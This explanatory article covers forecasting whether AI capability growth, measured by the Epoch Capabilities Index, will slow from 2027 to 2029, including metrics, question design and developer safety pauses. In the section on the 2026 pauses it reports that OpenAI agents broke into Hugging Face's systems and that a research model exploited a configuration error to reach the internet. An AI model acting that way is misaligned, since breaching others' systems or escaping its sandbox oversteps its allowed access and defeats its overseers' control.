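# Forecasting whether AI progress would slow or stall without intervention

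## What the question asks and what a forecaster needs to know first

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly for several years, and many plans for governing them assume they will keep improving. Forecasting a slowdown means estimating the probability that progress loses most of its speed, or nearly stops, without a law, agreement or safety pause causing it. This could happen because chips run short, investors lose patience, or current methods reach their limits.

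Anyone weighing a pause on AI development, or a strict rule, needs to estimate how likely progress is to slow or stall without intervention, because they have to compare the restricted future with the one that would have happened otherwise. Suppose a government considers a two-year halt to training more capable models. If progress would have kept its recent pace, the halt holds back two years of gains, along with their dangers and benefits. If progress was about to stall anyway, the halt holds back very little, and enforcing it adds little safety.

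One reference question is whether, with no intervention, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) will rise at less than half its recent rate over the three years 2027 to 2029. The ECI is a single score per AI model, published by the research institute Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which would add 42 points in three years. A gain of less than half that, 21 points, over the full three years is a slowdown. A stall is a severe slowdown, with a gain of less than a quarter of the trend, or 10.5 points. An intervention is a deliberate restriction of frontier AI development for safety or policy reasons, by a government, by agreement or by a developer alone, that goes beyond the rules in force when the question opens.

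### Why this is not a forecast of when human-level AI arrives

Whether AI progress would slow or stall without intervention is a question only about speed. Forecasters more often ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, where AGI roughly means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. That date depends on the speed of progress, but also on how good systems are today and how far away the chosen threshold is.

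A person can therefore expect AI progress to slow and still expect AGI soon. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, on the forum LessWrong, forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 but gives a median of three years until AGI. It attributes recent gains to a rapid expansion of one kind of training, which cannot keep expanding as fast once it takes up a sizable share of spending, but it also says that little further progress is needed to reach AGI. Conversely, a person with a very demanding definition of AGI could, without contradiction, expect steady growth through the 2030s and still put its arrival in the 2040s.

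### The measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and any single one is a poor instrument for long-run forecasting. Weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one, so differences within each group disappear. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI, which joins many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that the score of a model on a benchmark follows

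score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α a number for how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, a computer can search for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results together. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now draws on 41 benchmarks.

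The units are arbitrary, so a score means nothing on its own. Epoch AI fixed the scale, which has no maximum, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. A rise of 10 points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, so a change in the yearly gain indicates faster or slower progress. The index also has the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune models to popular benchmarks, and a single number doesn't distinguish a model that is strong at coding from one that is strong at interpreting images.

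METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent should complete at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, calculates it from over a hundred software tasks. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The same agent's horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate. Since the time horizon has grown by repeated doubling, analysts usually take its logarithm, which puts progress on a roughly straight line, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* explains.

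Both of these measure what comes out of AI development. The remaining terms concern what goes in.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. The name is slightly misleading, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the gain to better training data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method needs only 10²⁵ operations to do what used to take 3 × 10²⁵, a developer who still uses 3 × 10²⁵ has the equivalent of 9 × 10²⁵ under the old method. Effective compute is also the core input to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of the automation of work by AI.

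### Level and growth rate

A slowdown is a fall in the growth rate, so capabilities can keep rising during one. ECI scores alone make it hard to see how much they could rise, but the scores can be roughly converted to METR's time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, and at half that rate, about every eight and a half months.

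Over three years the difference is very large, yet the slow case is not small. Take an illustrative starting point of 16 hours, or two working days, and assume that the conversion continues to hold:

| Growth over three years | ECI gain | Time horizon multiplied by | Horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend rate | 42 points | about 340 | over two and a half working years |
| Upper edge of a slowdown | 21 points | about 18 | about seven working weeks |
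| Upper edge of a stall | 10.5 points | about 4 | under two working weeks |

So a forecaster who gives a high probability to a slowdown can still expect AI to improve substantially. A system that can complete seven-week software projects half the time would be far more useful, and far more dangerous if misused, than one limited to two-day projects. Someone deciding on a pause needs to know both the growth rate and the level that growth continues from.

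### Adding up growth in powers of ten

Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar amount of capability, so the pace of progress depends on how many tenfold increases the inputs provide each year. Counting in powers of ten also turns multiplication into addition.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.70 powers of ten a year. A common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, which adds 0.48. Effective compute therefore grows by 1.18 powers of ten, or about fifteenfold, every year. Dividing the 14 ECI points by 1.18 gives about 12 points per power of ten of effective compute.

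That last step assumes that every tenfold increase adds 12 points, whether it comes from compute or from algorithms. Some independent evidence supports the size of that number. Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, so compute was the main thing that varied within a family. Converted to the ECI scale, the average slope across the families is roughly 9 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the individual families range from about 7 to 14.

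However, Epoch AI reports that non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier since the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. With the same growth in inputs, 6 points a year would mean about 5 points per tenfold increase. Either each tenfold increase has produced a larger gain since 2024, or the reasoning models were themselves a large algorithmic gain that the threefold figure doesn't include.

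The second reading is plausible, given the figure's source. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces the figure to data from 2012 to 2023 that mainly concern pre-training, the first stage of training. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. *The least understood driver of AI progress* covers all stages of training and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

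This uncertainty could change the answer to the reference question. The next table keeps the trend at 14 points and compute growth at fivefold, and varies only the algorithmic figure. The last column illustrates an extreme case in which training compute stops growing at the start of 2027 while algorithms improve as before.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Powers of ten per year, with compute | ECI points per power of ten | Three-year gain with compute frozen |
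|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.18 | 11.9 | 17 points |
| 6x | 1.48 | 9.5 | 22 points |
| 10x | 1.70 | 8.2 | 25 points |

A complete freeze in compute produces a slowdown with the threefold figure but not with either of the higher figures, because algorithms alone then raise the index just past 21 points. All three rows fit the recent trend equally well, so a forecaster cannot tell from the trend which is right.

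The sum also treats its two terms as independent, and they may not be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed key innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. Earlier work had estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Even after adding gains reported in other studies, they could account for less than 100-fold at small scale. Their scaling experiments suggest that much of the rest comes from methods whose advantage grows with compute. If so, a freeze in compute would also reduce the measured algorithmic gains, and the last column of the table is too optimistic. However, Epoch AI observed in its early 2026 article that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if algorithmic gains depend that heavily on scale.

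### The argument that progress sustains itself or slows by about 2030

The growth account shows that recent progress has required about fifteen times more effective compute each year. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues about how long this growth can last. It was first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026.

The article starts from the premise that steady progress needs exponentially growing inputs. More compute requires more money, chips and electricity. Better algorithms require more researchers, because each discovery makes the next one harder. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025. The article estimates that these inputs can keep growing at current rates until at least 2028, but not much beyond 2030. AI chips already use around half of the most advanced manufacturing capacity,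 so their share cannot keep rising for much longer, and the supply of able researchers is finite.

If AI systems by then bring in enough revenue to pay for their own expansion and do enough of the research to replace the missing researchers, progress continues or accelerates. Otherwise it slows. 80,000 Hours estimates that this will be decided around 2028 to 2032.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, also holds that compute, data and algorithmic efficiency will plausibly keep growing near their historical rates for about five years. The claim that progress will then either become self-sustaining or slow down is more debatable, and 80,000 Hours admits to "simplifying a bit". AI could take over part of the research and hold growth at, say, 70% of the trend rate, which is neither self-sustaining progress nor a slowdown as defined above. Very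 large revenues could also push the limits back, since developers could pay several times more for electricity and finance new chip factories. A new method may also arrive, as reasoning models did in 2024, when many observers thought progress was fading.

Progress could also slow earlier, for reasons that have little to do with inputs. The article's own case against rapid progress is that AI may stay poor at long, ill-defined tasks whose results are hard to check. Revenue would then level off once the easily checked work is automated, and investment would fall.

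The severity of the slow branch also matters. 80,000 Hours expects progress to slow gradually rather than halt suddenly. If only compute growth falls, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. That is 40% to 67% of the trend rate, a range that includes values on both sides of the threshold for a slowdown. If growth in the research workforce falls sharply as well, the same progress would take five to seven years, or 29% to 40% of the trend rate, which is clearly a slowdown but not a stall.

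The timing makes an even larger difference. If 2027 and 2028 stay on trend, the ECI gains 28 points in those two years, and the answer to the reference question is no whatever happens in 2029. Even if the harshest of these rates began at the start of 2028, the three-year total would be about 22 points, just above the threshold. The argument could be correct about the early 2030s and still give little reason to expect a slowdown between 2027 and 2029. The limits would have to take effect in 2027, or slow progress more than 80,000 Hours describes, to cause a slowdown in that period.

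"Absent a major pause", the article's author gives 40% to a fast scenario with transformative AI within a few years, 30% to a medium one in which it arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else, and adds that the figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. We can't derive the probability of a slowdown from these figures, because they forecast when transformative AI will arrive, and the medium scenario includes both a slowdown after 2029 and, quite possibly, AI that outperforms human experts a few years later.

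## Wording a question that can be resolved

A forecast of a slowdown can be checked only if the question specifies a measure, a threshold, a time window and a source of resolution, meaning the person or publication that settles the answer. The question also has to state in advance what happens if the measure becomes unusable. A question can fail on any of these points. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from volunteers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Not all of the other 42 were failures, since the longest questions ran for more than six years and were still open.

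### The measure

The most obvious measure is the best score on a well-known benchmark, but few benchmarks stay useful for the whole window. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two examples. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a model needs to gain only about 13 ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, which takes less than a year at the trend rate. On WeirdML, the same rise takes about 35 points, or two and a half years. Either benchmark would lose most of its useful range before a three-year window ended, and its scores would flatten whether or not progress had slowed.

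Some benchmark questions never resolve. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* covered the best results on four benchmarks before September 2026. Three parts resolved normally, but Metaculus annulled the part on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Researchers also disagree about when a benchmark is saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) proposes calling a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models, even if none has a perfect score.

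The ECI avoids much of this problem because harder benchmarks take over as older ones saturate. It also suits a question about growth. Ho and colleagues gave their statistical model no information about release dates, yet the estimated capabilities still rose in a roughly straight line over time. A lasting fall to half that rate would clearly bend the line.

Equal steps on almost any scale of this kind may not represent equal increases in capability. The post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in intelligence as a step from 115 to 130. The size of an ECI point likewise depends on modelling assumptions. The post adds that people build benchmarks around the models of the day, so a shared measurement error could explain why both the ECI and the time horizon accelerated in 2024. This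 is a good reason not to treat half the ECI growth as half the underlying progress. It matters less for a question about the index itself, because forecasters can agree on what the index will do even if they disagree about what it means.

METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit, since people outside AI research understand an hour of expert work. But it is based mainly on software tasks from a single organisation, and METR struggles to measure it once models can complete the longest of those tasks.

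Training compute and investment are easier to define, but they are inputs to progress. Investment can continue without the expected gains, and better methods can raise capability while compute stays flat. *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"* (Anthony, 2018) shows the risk of using a convenient substitute. The 79 forecasters on Metaculus predicted a value of -0.632 for the end of 2021, and the question resolved in February 2022 at -0.5. The forecasting worked, but an AI winter usually means a period when money and interest leave the field, and one can't tell from a score of -0.5 how quickly the best systems improved.

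### The threshold

Words such as "plateau" need a number and a point of comparison. In Metaculus' *Will AI capabilities plateau with the next generation (GPT-5, etc.) of language models?*, forecasters at one point gave 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 20% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and 18% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2 Ultra. Without a fixed comparison, the same release can count as a plateau or as normal progress. The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 make this easy to see:

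| New model | Earlier model | Months between releases | ECI gain | Gain expected at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | 29 | 23.8 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5 | o3-pro | 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude 3 Opus | 15 | 16.5 | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

Claude Opus 4's gain over the previous Opus model was almost exactly on trend, but its 1.2-point gain over the model Anthropic had released three months earlier was well under half the trend rate and smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Product names can also make a question hard to resolve. Epoch AI's list has no Gemini 2 Ultra, only models such as Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so someone would have to decide which one the forecasters meant.

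The same problem divided traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. In *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether deep learning would hit a wall by the end of 2025. He defined a wall as a rate of advance that "has slowed greatly compared to the pace of 2021-2023", and counted only the underlying capabilities of AI systems, not their economic effects. One trader asked what would happen if each new model was better than the last but cost far more for a small gain. Another thought the definition plainly allowed for steady but slower improvement. A third replied that this would be diminishing returns, which he wouldn't call a wall, but conceded that Mowshowitz had defined it that way. Someone else wondered whether progress would be "greatly slowed" or "somewhat slowed".

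One early purchase moved the price from 31% to 36%, but by September 2024 it had fallen to 23%. The fall could mean that traders had become more optimistic about AI or that more of them had adopted a strict reading of "wall", and it is impossible to tell which from the price alone.

A threshold of half the trend rate removes that ambiguity. If growth returned to the pace of non-reasoning models, 6 points a year, the index would gain 18 points in three years, which is a slowdown but not a stall. A stall requires average growth below 3.5 points a year, far slower than anything in the index's recent record.

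### The window

AI progress reaches the public in separate releases, so a question covering a short window mostly measures when companies launch models. Thirteen reasoning models set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, with gaps of up to three and a half months between them. In a Manifold market on whether the time horizon was still doubling every six months, a trader could not decide how to treat a month with no new best model. Skipping the month and carrying an older model forward gave different growth rates. He settled on the simpler test of whether any model reached a time horizon of three and a half hours that year. A question about the record at two fixed dates also avoids this problem.

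The start of the window still matters. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to 31 December 2026, reaches 169.9, with a 90% interval of 166.2 to 176.3 for the next record-setting model. If the record on that day is at the top of the interval, 6.4 points above the line, and later records return to the line, the measured gain over one year would be 7.6 points instead of 14, just over half the trend. Over three years it would be 35.6 instead of 42, too close to the trend to be mistaken for a slowdown. However, a longer window can miss a slowdown that begins in its last year.

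The dates in the rules also need to match those in the title. Manifold's *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall*, whose full title places the wall between 2023 and 2025, stood at 21% in December 2025. Its creator plans to compare the best model of 2026 with the best of 2025, which would give little evidence about the years in the title. The creator also reversed the answers, so the market resolves No if there has been no significant progress, and declined to define "significant" in advance. Under that rule, 21% would be the chance of significant progress, but a trader who went by the title would read it as the chance of a wall.

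### The source of resolution

Mowshowitz will resolve his market by his own evaluation of consensus opinion, using a poll if he needs one. Unlike an index, an informed judge can discount scores that a developer has inflated by training for the test, and can consider abilities that no benchmark covers. But traders then have to forecast the judge's decision as well as the technology.

A question that depends on one person's change of forecast may not show whether progress slowed, especially if that person has strong expectations. Manifold's *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* (2025) depends on statements by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. It resolves Yes even if he says only that new models slightly influenced him towards a later date for AGI. Someone who expects extremely fast progress might move to a later date after a year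 of merely fast progress, so a Yes wouldn't imply a slowdown.

A rule for unclear cases can also change what the price means. In *Will GPT5 show clear signs of diminishing returns?*, Doucet chose to resolve anything ambiguous as No, which guarantees an answer but lowers the price. For example, if a trader thinks diminishing returns are 40% likely but expects clear signs in only half of those cases, they should pay 20%. Doucet also found that he had mixed the size of the jump in capability with its cost, and opened a separate market for the jump alone.

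### The dispute over the LEAP scenarios

One way to avoid relying on a single judge is to have a panel of experts resolve the question. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panelists would then say each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert expected 28% to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid. FRI first presented these shares of panelists as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

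Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out why it mattered. The original text of the report, its footnote and the survey form corresponded to three different questions:

| Question | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Main text of the report |
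| How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | Footnote |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | Survey form |

Take a respondent who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, and would wrongly declare it 20% of the time when progress had not been rapid. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

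which is well above 23%, even though her view of AI hasn't changed.

The expected share of votes is different again. Suppose the panel has 57 members, and she expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. FRI scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two cases weighted by their probabilities, a little over a third of the panel. If FRI used absolute error, her best answer would be the number in the likelier case, 13 members or about 23%. Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation at the end of a question that ran to three and a half pages. At least one, the superforecaster David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread it. The answers therefore probably reflect a mixture of interpretations, and nobody can now tell which respondents used which.

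FRI corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. Ezra Karger, one of its authors, defended asking about the panel's vote because a forecast of that vote can be scored in 2030, when people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. He argued that the question also separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from what that expert thinks colleagues will conclude. He thought the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

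titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, and that some questions need to be scoreable. But one number cannot separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. An answer of 50% might come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to notice, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal would have asked directly for the probability of each scenario, and then put one or two scoreable questions about the panel's vote alongside it. That would have kept most of what Karger wanted, at the cost of a longer survey.

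Bouchard's other objection, which matters more for forecasting a slowdown, was that the slow scenario already included large gains. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%, and suspected that offering them as the minimum had pulled the answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, that more scenarios would have tired respondents, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

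The reply is a reasonable defence of a short survey, but it also shows why the 28% can't be used as the probability of a slowdown. The figure is a share of votes, and the "slow" category covers everything from a complete halt to substantial growth. Even if the survey had asked for the probability that "slow" fits best, the answer would not show whether the ECI will gain more or less than 21 points.

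### When the index changes or stops

An ECI score is an estimate that can change after a model's release. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that all the data are fitted jointly, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others. In Epoch AI's earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 153.99 to 152.03, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 led by 153.31 to 153.06. Recent record scores have also moved. Epoch AI's score for Claude Fable 5 was 161 in a June 2026 report by the news site ProPakistani (2026) and 162.5 in the September table.

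Changes of a point or two are small compared with 42 points of expected growth, but they can decide a close case. Suppose the record for the end of 2026 is first estimated at 168.5 and later revised to 170. If the record three years later is 190.5, the gain is 22 points with the old starting score and 20.5 with the new one. Taking both scores from the same edition solves this, because a revision that raises all recent models' scores equally doesn't change the gain.

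Epoch AI could also change the two scores that fix the scale. The FAQ doesn't rule this out, but *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a "rough plan" to keep both. If the scores do change, a simple conversion can restore the old scale.

Saturation is harder to deal with. The index can avoid it only as long as Epoch AI keeps adding hard enough benchmarks, although the same introduction calls the index "saturation-proof". A model enters the index only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjustment for guessing. If new models scored above 90% on almost every benchmark, they could not enter. The record would then stop rising because the tests were too easy, and the question would wrongly resolve as a stall.

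The index is more likely to run out of hard tests when progress is fast, so annulling the question in such cases would over-represent slow progress among the outcomes that count. A fallback measure is better, but METR's time horizon is an imperfect one because it is not independent of the ECI. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists it as a component, so the two could fail together.

### The reference question in full

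> If there is no intervention, will the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by less than 21 points between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2029?

The following rules settle the answer. The resolver is a person whom the organisers name before the question opens on 1 January 2027.

1. A gain below 21 points is a slowdown and resolves the question Yes. A gain below 10.5 points is also a stall. A gain of 21 points or more resolves it No.
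2. The starting score is the highest central estimate for any model released by 31 December 2026. The final score is the highest for any model released by 31 December 2029. Epoch AI's release dates apply, and models that a developer has not released do not count.
3. Both scores come from the last edition of the index that Epoch AI publishes by 31 March 2030. Scores in earlier editions have no effect.
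4. If Epoch AI has changed the scale, the resolver converts the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The thresholds stay at 21 and 10.5 points.
5. If Epoch AI has stopped updating the index, or its benchmarks have become too easy to place the newest models, the resolver applies Epoch AI's published method to public benchmark results, including harder benchmarks.
6. If too few results exist for that, the resolver uses METR's 50% time horizon for the best models at the same two dates and counts each doubling as 5 points. Fewer than 4.2 doublings is then a slowdown, and fewer than 2.1 a stall. If METR can give only a lower limit for the gain, and that limit is at least 4.2 doublings, the answer is No.
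7. If none of this gives an answer, the resolver annuls the question.

The three months in the third rule give Epoch AI time to test models released just before the deadline. The conversion in the sixth rule is acceptable as a late fallback, but it is rough, so a result close to 4.2 doublings would deserve little confidence. The words "with no intervention" need their own rules because the resolver cannot look up what would have happened without an intervention.

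### Asking for the whole distribution

A yes-or-no answer to the reference question leaves out much of what a forecaster believes. The two forecasters in this illustrative table both give a slowdown a 20% chance:

| ECI gain over three years | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10.5 points (stall) | 2% | 12% |
| 10.5 to 21 points | 18% | 8% |
| 21 to 42 points | 60% | 30% |
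| Above 42 points | 20% | 50% |

The first forecaster expects growth somewhat below the trend. The second thinks progress has an even chance of beating the trend, but considers a stall six times as likely as the first does. A government deciding on a two-year halt would want to know which of them is right, but they give the same answer to the yes-or-no question.

Real forecasts show the same thing. In Metaculus' *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model* (2021), forecasters predicted the best result by the end of 2024 on the Penn Treebank, an old test of next-word prediction where lower scores are better. Their median was 19.95, with a lower quartile of 12.66 and an upper quartile of 20.37. A question about whether the score would fall below 20 would have drawn an answer near 50% and hidden the quarter of the probability they gave to scores below 12.66, a far better result.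 Metaculus later annulled the perplexity question too, so asking for a distribution doesn't make a question resolvable if its measure fails.

A distribution also remains useful if the threshold changes. If Epoch AI re-estimated the recent trend at 16 points a year, half of that trend would be 24 points over three years, and anyone with the full distribution could read off the new probability. A distribution also avoids a sharp divide between nearly identical outcomes, such as 20.9 and 21.1 points. Another reason to ask for one is that individual uncertainty about AI is large. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in expert forecasts to uncertainty within each expert and the rest to disagreement between experts.

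A forecaster can give the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of their forecast for the three-year gain. A smooth curve through these points gives the probabilities of a gain below 21 points and below 10.5 points. Forecasters can also give the same percentiles for the end of 2027 and 2028, which takes a few more minutes and lets them check their expectations against the index before the window closes.

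## Handling the condition "without intervention"

The resolver has to decide which events count as interventions and what happens to the question if one occurs. Forecasters also face a selection problem, because governments and developers are more likely to intervene when AI is advancing quickly. The futures in which nobody intervenes are therefore not a fair sample of how AI would progress if left alone.

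### Which restrictions count

The United States already deliberately limits exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls will be in force when the question opens, so they belong in the baseline. The recent trend of 14 points a year also arose under them, and a forecaster who removed them would have to describe a world that nobody has observed. Tighter controls adopted in 2028 would be an intervention, though probably a weak one for this question, because the ECI record depends on the best model anywhere and American companies have set the recent records.

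Suppose a US state stops connecting new data centres to its electricity grid. The halt is part of the default if it results from an ordinary shortage of grid capacity, but it is an intervention if legislators want to hold back AI. Many real cases would be mixed, since anger about electricity bills and fear of AI can lead to the same vote. "Policy" in the definition therefore has to mean policy on AI, or every planning rule would count. A practical test is whether the halt would also apply to a steelworks that needed as much power.

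Investors who withdraw because returns disappoint them are also part of the no-intervention default. Investors who withdraw because they expect a strict law are harder to classify, since that fear would vanish if intervention were ruled out. But nobody can measure how much of a fall in investment comes from that fear, so the workable rule is to treat every investor's decision as part of the default.

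A developer's decision to pause or delay a model counts as an intervention if the reason is safety, but not if the chips came late or the results were poor. Outsiders may be unable to tell which reason applies. A company with a disappointing training run has a reason to call the delay a safety measure, and the resolver would then record an intervention when progress had actually slowed without one.

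Laws can also exist for years without restricting anyone. Rodriguez (2026) describes two designs in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. Under a checkpoint system, a company may keep improving a model until it reaches a dangerous level of capability, and must then prove that it can control the model before going further. A compute ceiling limits how much computing power anyone may use for one model. A checkpoint causes almost no delay if the company can supply the proof at once, and a ceiling causes none if it is above what developers already use. It makes sense to count such a law as an intervention from the day it first holds back a frontier model.

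### The pauses of 2026

Developers restricted their own work several times in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it paused because its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July and its upcoming model Astra showed signs of critical hacking ability. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the paper was published, but smaller runs continued.

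In September, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which puts the start at 20 September. OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns raised by its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

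Anthropic followed on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the delay at six weeks, from November to January, and reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

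All of these fit the definition of an intervention, yet their possible effect on a three-year total is small. The last column below assumes that each pause stopped all frontier progress everywhere for its full length:

| Pause | Length | ECI points lost at the trend rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | 2 weeks | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | 0.4 |
| Anthropic, November to January | 6 weeks | 1.6 |

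The total is about 2.6 points, compared with an expected gain of 42. Even if the pauses had lasted twice as long, they could not have turned progress at the trend rate into a slowdown. They also stopped much less than the table assumes. The index records the best model from any developer, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of delays using a model of AI development built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, delaying pre-training by six weeks while other research continues pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. A 14-day waiting period kept up throughout the automation of AI research delays full automation of that research by about two weeks and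 automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

A forecaster should keep a window that contains safety pauses and check whether the pauses could have changed the answer. Discarding every such window would leave almost nothing to score if developers keep behaving as they did in 2026. Losing two or three points to pauses could change the answer if the index gained 20 points, but not if it gained 35.

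A withheld release needs different treatment from a training pause, which can delay every later model. If a developer withholds a finished model for four months and then releases it, the record is lower only during those months, so the three-year gain is affected only if the first or last day of the window falls within them. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have set a record and is still unreleased on 31 December 2026, the starting score will be too low, and part of the 2027 gain will be progress OpenAI had already made.

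Outsiders cannot check any of this closely. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts. It also notes that the company's stock-market prospectus of 26 October had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there carries legal risk. That is decent evidence of some delay, but the only evidence for its length is the company's own statement.

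Larger interventions are now plausible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants legislation to slow it. Among other measures, he proposes a mandatory waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. At the trend rate, that delay equals about 4 to 6 ECI points, though the conversion is rough because progress in Lifland's model speeds up as AI takes over research.

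### Conditional and counterfactual forecasts

Even after "intervention" is defined, "the probability of a stall without intervention" can still mean two things. A conditional forecast gives the share of futures with no intervention in which progress stalls. A counterfactual forecast gives the probability of a stall if intervention were ruled out, including in futures where someone would otherwise have intervened.

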